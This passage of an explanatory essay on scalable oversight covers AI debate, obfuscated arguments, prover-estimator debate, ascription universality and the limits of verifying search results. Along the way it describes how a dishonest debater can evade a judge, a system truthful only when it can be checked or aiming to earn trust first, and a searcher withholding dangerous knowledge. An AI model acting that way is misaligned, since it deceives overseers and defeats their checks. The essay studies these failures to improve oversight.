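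Debate is a proposal for checking only a small part of such an argument. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question. One splits its argument into subclaims, the other picks a subclaim to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a subclaim that a human judge can settle. If the argument has a million steps and the opponent always knows which half contains the mistake, about 20 rounds are enough to find it.

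Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report that this failed when people played the debaters. A dishonest debater could often produce what they call an obfuscated argument, which has three features:

- A small number of faulty steps make the whole argument invalid.
- There are too many steps for a random check to have much chance of finding the faulty ones.
- Neither debater knows where the faults are, although both know that the conclusion is wrong.

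The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument, and the judge can't easily tell the two situations apart.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. For example, if 15 were prime, 2¹⁴ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, but it leaves 4. The honest debater uses a test of this kind to show that RSA-2048 has prime factors. The dishonest one replies that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If she could always tell which claim to challenge, she could factor the number by halving the range of possible factors about a thousand times.

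Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that a failure to find a factor is therefore weak evidence. The physics questions in their experiments worried them more because, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every one they had studied. To build one, a debater chooses a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the desired answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true otherwise. The debater assumes the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. The debater soon has a set of substantial assumptions, some of them false, and doesn't know which.

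They concluded that an overseer can trust only arguments that are small enough to check or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. If a million-step argument has one fatal error, checking 1,000 random steps has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of the steps are wrong, checking 50 random steps finds an error more than 99 per cent of the time. A long formal proof is not robust in this sense, but an overseer can still trust it because Lean can check every step with little compute.

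### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a protocol in which the opponent does not have to find the mistake. It has four main steps:

1. The prover answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
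4. They continue with that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

The prover's reward grows with the error in the estimator's probability, but only if the prover correctly says whether that probability is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, so the estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The one the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error is at most about 0.01. A dishonest prover therefore gains little from a false subclaim it can't identify.

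Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over the questions, an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's gains in this way with computation comparable to the prover's. For an honest prover to win, it must also be able to answer all the subquestions in its argument, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims change the conclusion only slightly. Specifically, if each subclaim's answer has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have probability at most ρ × ε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

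In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug support it. If a random quarter of those favourable studies turned out to be flawed, the majority would disappear. Each favourable study then has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. If an argument instead needs all ten of its subclaims, one random error would defeat it, and each subclaim has a 1/10 chance of being the wrong one, so ρ is 10.

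This protection also makes the protocol reject correct arguments if the prover can find no stable way to present them. Its guarantees also weaken quickly for long chains of necessary steps. With d levels of division, the honest prover is guaranteed a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If a million-step proof divides into halves, ρ is 2 and d is about 20, so the guarantee is about one part in two million. The proven bound on the estimator's work grows with the square of that two million, so it far exceeds the work of checking a million steps one by one. The bound also grows by a factor of eight for each extra subclaim per round, which limits the protocol to a few subclaims per round.

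The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence better than it suits delicate derivations. It also assumes that the prover can find a stable decomposition, which may itself require exploratory search. An earlier version of the proof had an error in the main theorem that came from its definition of stability. Three of the authors found and fixed the error.

### What the searcher knows

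An overseer can correctly verify an answer and still miss something important that the searcher knows. Suppose a model recommends a new material for water pipes, and tests confirm that the material is strong and cheap, as predicted. The model may also have learned to predict that the material will release a poison after twenty years, but nobody asked about that.

Christiano proposed a stricter standard for question-answering systems, which he called ascription universality. It compares the system's beliefs with those that a person could reasonably attribute to any sufficiently simple computation, C. Someone who learned both the system's estimate of a quantity and C's estimate should expect the true value to be near the system's. Roughly, the system should already have taken account of all the useful information in C. In the pipe example, an overseer that met this standard would know about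 the poison. Christiano stressed that the definition was preliminary and that it depends on who is judging, since people start with different knowledge.

A good record on checkable questions does not meet this standard. A system that is always truthful and one that is truthful only when somebody can check are equally likely to give a thousand correct answers, so you can't tell from the record which one you have. You may have other reasons to favour the simpler explanation, as people do when they extend a successful scientific method to new cases. But those reasons are weaker if the system might have an aim best served by earning your trust first.

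This is why Christiano, in the 2018 exchange about creative search, said that the difficult problem was to carry out the search without introducing malign optimisation, meaning a process inside the search that works towards ends its overseers don't share. Even without such a process, searching through more candidates lets more bad designs pass the test. Suppose one candidate design in a million is good, and the test wrongly passes one bad design in 10,000. In a search of a million candidates, about 100 bad designs and one good one will pass. If some candidates are also optimised to pass the test, the error rate could be much higher.

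### Where checking is enough

The risk is small when the overseer chooses the theorem and accepts only a formal proof of it. A harmful searcher can refuse to help, but it can't make a false statement pass unless the checker has a bug or the formal statement is wrong. A large program is harder to make safe because it runs after the check. It could pass every test and still behave differently on a date nobody tested.

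Supporters can extend the reply by making the certificate part of the task. A buyer of software could accept only programs that come with a machine-checked proof that they never reveal a password. The searcher then has to find both the program and the proof, by any method. This requirement might rule out the fastest program, but the buyer doesn't need to understand how the searcher found the one she accepts. It works for any property she can state exactly, but for no others.

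The reply also works for predictions that people can test soon and easily, and for conclusions that rest on many independent observations. In these cases, an overseer may not need to divide the search. The reply fails for many of the tasks that motivated amplification, such as choosing an economic policy, because the goal is hard to state and the consequences come late. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments small or robust enough to verify. For those decisions, the overseer needs some reason to trust the search itself.
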